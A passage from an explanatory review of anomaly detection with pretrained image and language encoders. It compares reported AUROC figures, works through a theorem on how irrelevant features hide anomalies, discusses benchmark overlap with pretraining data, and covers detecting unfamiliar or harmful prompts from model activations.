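| Trunk hidden | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Winged elephant | (3, 4, 5) | (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 0.29 |

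Unlike distance in feature space, the second term can detect the wings, because it compares the explanation with the image itself. But if the encoder ignored clouds, this term would give the same 0.29 to an ordinary elephant in front of a strange cloud. For anomalies that depend on an object's class, the method therefore compares late-layer features instead of pixels.

Adding the second term improved the results modestly. On a test that pairs each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class most easily confused with it, the full method has an AUROC of 0.911, against 0.894 for the best earlier method. On industrial defects it has 0.893, against 0.864, though PatchCore, which compares small image patches, reaches 0.991. The paper gives the full method's average over eight data sets as 0.953, but the eight figures average 0.946. It also reports about 40% fewer errors with thresholds chosen using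 labelled anomalies, but describes these errors as missed anomalies in some places and as false alarms in others.

The gains vary by class. With dogs as the normal data and wolves as the anomalies, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. With trucks as the normal data and pickup trucks as the anomalies, it stayed at 0.83. The encoder had trained on ImageNet, which includes wolves, so the improvement on wolves can't be due to features absent from pretraining. The experiment shows that an encoder can make little use of differences that would help detection, but it doesn't measure how often pretraining leaves those differences out altogether.

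### Features that get in the way

Broader training might supply the missing features, but it also adds irrelevant ones, which can hide an anomaly as they hid the elephant's wings in the earlier example. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) prove a theorem in *No Free Lunch* about how quickly this happens.

In the theorem, normal inputs have d independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anomalies differ only in the first feature, whose mean is Δ. A threshold on the density is then a threshold on the squared distance from the centre. For normal inputs, this distance averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). For anomalies it averages d + Δ². (The proof sketch once prints this as 2d + Δ², but a later step has it right.) The gap between the averages stays at Δ² however many features there are, while the spread keeps growing. For large d, the share of anomalies caught exceeds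 the share of false alarms by about

Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd),

where y is the threshold's distance above the normal average, in standard deviations.

Hoshen's example is a bird with a very long beak. If its beak is 4 standard deviations longer than average and the detector may flag 5% of normal birds, it catches these shares of long-beaked birds:

| Features | Long-beaked birds caught |
| --- | --- |
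| 1 (beak length only) | 98% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

Each of these representations includes beak length exactly, but ordinary variation in the other features, such as posture and background, hides differences in beak length.

Real features showed the same problem. Reiss and colleagues took DINO, an older relative of DINOv3, and tested it on images that differed from the normal ones in one chosen respect. In the test on expressions, for instance, the normal images were many people with the same expression. They compared nearest-neighbour distance with a linear classifier that had trained on labelled anomalies, much like Garrepalli's oracle. The figures are AUROCs:

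| What makes an image anomalous | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different model of car | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| A car seen from a different height | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| A different person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A different facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| A different style of beard | 0.606 | 0.942 |

DINO's features contain a lot of information about expressions and beards, but the distance score barely uses it because changes in identity or camera angle move the features much further than a smile does. Reiss and colleagues argue that the detector must be given information about which differences matter, and here the labels provide it.

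They also tested fine-tuning the encoder on a developer's guess about which attribute will matter. In a related test with several normal expressions, fine-tuning it to identify expressions gave an AUROC of 0.708 for the expression it hadn't seen, while fine-tuning it to identify people gave only 0.553. Hoshen concludes that no single representation suits every anomaly detection task. He thinks knowledge of the task can overcome this in industry, where engineers know how their products tend to fail, but not in scientific discovery, where the important anomalies are unexpected.

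DINOv3's larger encoders produce more features and still detect similar classes better. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds Δ fixed, because a better encoder can increase Δ. The small DINOv3 encoder has 384 features and the large one has 1,024, which multiplies √d by 1.63. Under the theorem's assumptions, detection improves if Δ² grows by more than this factor. Training that favours differences between kinds of object probably increases Δ² enough for new classes, but not necessarily for expressions. The first table also shows a slight decline on house numbers, so a larger encoder isn't better for every anomaly.

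For the ecologist, the type of anomaly therefore matters more than the size of the encoder. Almost any pretrained encoder emphasises the differences between a leaf and a mayfly. But two mayfly species may differ only in the shape of a gill, and the encoder may record that shape while giving far more weight to how the insect lies in the tray.

### When pretraining includes the anomalies

A pretrained detector has two training sets: the large collection used to train its encoder and the normal data that define what it should accept. An image can fall outside the normal data even if the encoder trained on many like it. For a detector fitted to 54 taxa, a beetle from outside those taxa is an anomaly even if the encoder trained on a million beetles. Flagging that beetle shows that the detector can distinguish between kinds of images its encoder has already seen, but not that it can handle kinds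 the encoder has never seen.

Whether this overlap makes a test misleading depends on the test's purpose. If the unknown insects in a stream are mostly species with photographs already online, the detector will have the same advantage in use. If the ecologist is looking for undescribed species, a test on well-photographed ones will probably make the detector look better than it is. Every image set in Barkley and colleagues' comparison is older than DINOv3, so none of the anomalies is of a kind that first appeared after the encoder was trained. A cleaner test would withhold some classes from pretraining, or use objects and species that nobody had photographed before pretraining ended.

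Overlap between the anomalies and the normal data causes a different problem. *ClusterMine* estimates that about 60% of the content of Places, a common set of "anomalous" scenes, overlaps with ImageNet's known classes, so a detector can be penalised there for correctly accepting a known object. Of the six CLIP detectors, the one that ranks first on Places ranks last on NINCOv2, a set hand-picked to have almost no overlap. A high average score on the usual distant anomalies may therefore partly reflect a tendency to reject known objects.

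### What counts as unfamiliar text

Most possible texts are gibberish, just as most possible images are static. The useful part of the surrounding region consists of sensible texts that the system wasn't meant to handle. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news. Smaller changes can matter too, and the paper cites an observation that models trained on BBC articles often respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

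A general-purpose language model has no obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, note that this boundary "became blurry" once models were trained on broad collections from the web. Researchers therefore usually define normal data by the application's purpose. For a banking assistant, a question about a lost card is normal but one about a lost suitcase is not, even though the underlying model's training data covers both.

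Some detectors for such requests use pretrained encoders but still train on outliers. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) freezes two sentence encoders and trains a small classifier on top. Its outliers are general questions from another data set and vectors made by mixing those of two known kinds of request. The paper reports large gains over earlier methods, but DROID also changes the encoders and the classifier, so the gains don't show how much the outliers contribute.

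Another method uses the pretrained language model as a reference distribution. The developer fine-tunes a copy on normal text and scores each prompt by its log probability under the original model minus its log probability under the copy. A card question with −50 under the original and −35 under the copy scores −15. A recipe with −80 and −90 scores 10, so it ranks as more anomalous. But a prompt in an unusual code might have −300 under both models, score 0, and rank as less anomalous than the recipe. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits the method's success to the original model's broad knowledge of unfamiliar text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) objects that the method assumes the original model covers all anomalies.

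### Detecting unfamiliar prompts from hidden activations

A language model computes a vector of activations for each piece of text at each layer. A detector can use these before the model writes an answer, so it needs no separate encoder. Barkley and colleagues averaged the activations over each prompt and applied the same Mahalanobis score as for images. In CLINC150, the normal examples are requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, and the anomalies are requests for anything else. SST consists of film reviews, and text from other sources serves as anomalies. BERT is a much older language model, from 2018.

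| Model | CLINC150 AUROC | SST AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Larger models are clearly better at spotting requests outside the chatbot's services, but none of the Qwen3 models beats BERT on film reviews. Barkley and colleagues write that these detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels, which is true of the BERT methods in their comparison. However, SNGP, which was trained with labels, did better on similar requests, scoring 0.969, so training on the task can still help.

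Shaheen and Mendelson studied how activations change from layer to layer in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activations as a few active features out of about 16,000. For each prompt, they kept the ten strongest features in each layer. They counted how often each feature in one layer was followed by each feature in the next, using only normal prompts, and gave high anomaly scores to prompts with rare transitions.

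In a preliminary test on 12 pairs of data sets, checking which single features had occurred in normal prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs of features in neighbouring layers gave 0.916. The final method was competitive with the fine-tuned likelihood ratio on three sets of similar prompts, but with the smaller Gemma-2 model it did much worse on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to a form of feature collapse in which many of the 150 services activate the same few features. The collapse may come from the autoencoder or from keeping only ten features, rather than from the language model. Barkley and colleagues' better results on CLINC150 are consistent with this, though they used other models and may have divided the data differently.

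Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning helps. The survey cites a study of LLaMA models in which fine-tuning on normal text could improve detection. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning for a task broke up the clusters that pretraining had formed, so that unfamiliar text could fall into the gaps. Both findings may be right, since fine-tuning can emphasise the differences that reveal some anomalies and suppress those that reveal others.

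Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, models about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything unlike them as possibly harmful. It uses three separate text encoders, so we can learn little from it about the activations of the model it protects. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a set of offensive social media posts, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best other method. But the safe prompts come from collections of instructions for chatbots, so T3 may partly be distinguishing instructions from social media posts. A harmful request can be a plain, fluent question, and a harmless one can be very strange, although Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks must depart from ordinary language.

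None of these experiments on hidden activations covers the leading language models of 2026. The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, and companies rarely let outsiders read the activations of their most capable systems. Both of Barkley and colleagues' text data sets are several years older than Qwen3, which may have been trained on them. The experiments don't test whether the improvement from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters continues in much larger models, or whether it extends to prompts unlike anything in the models' pretraining.
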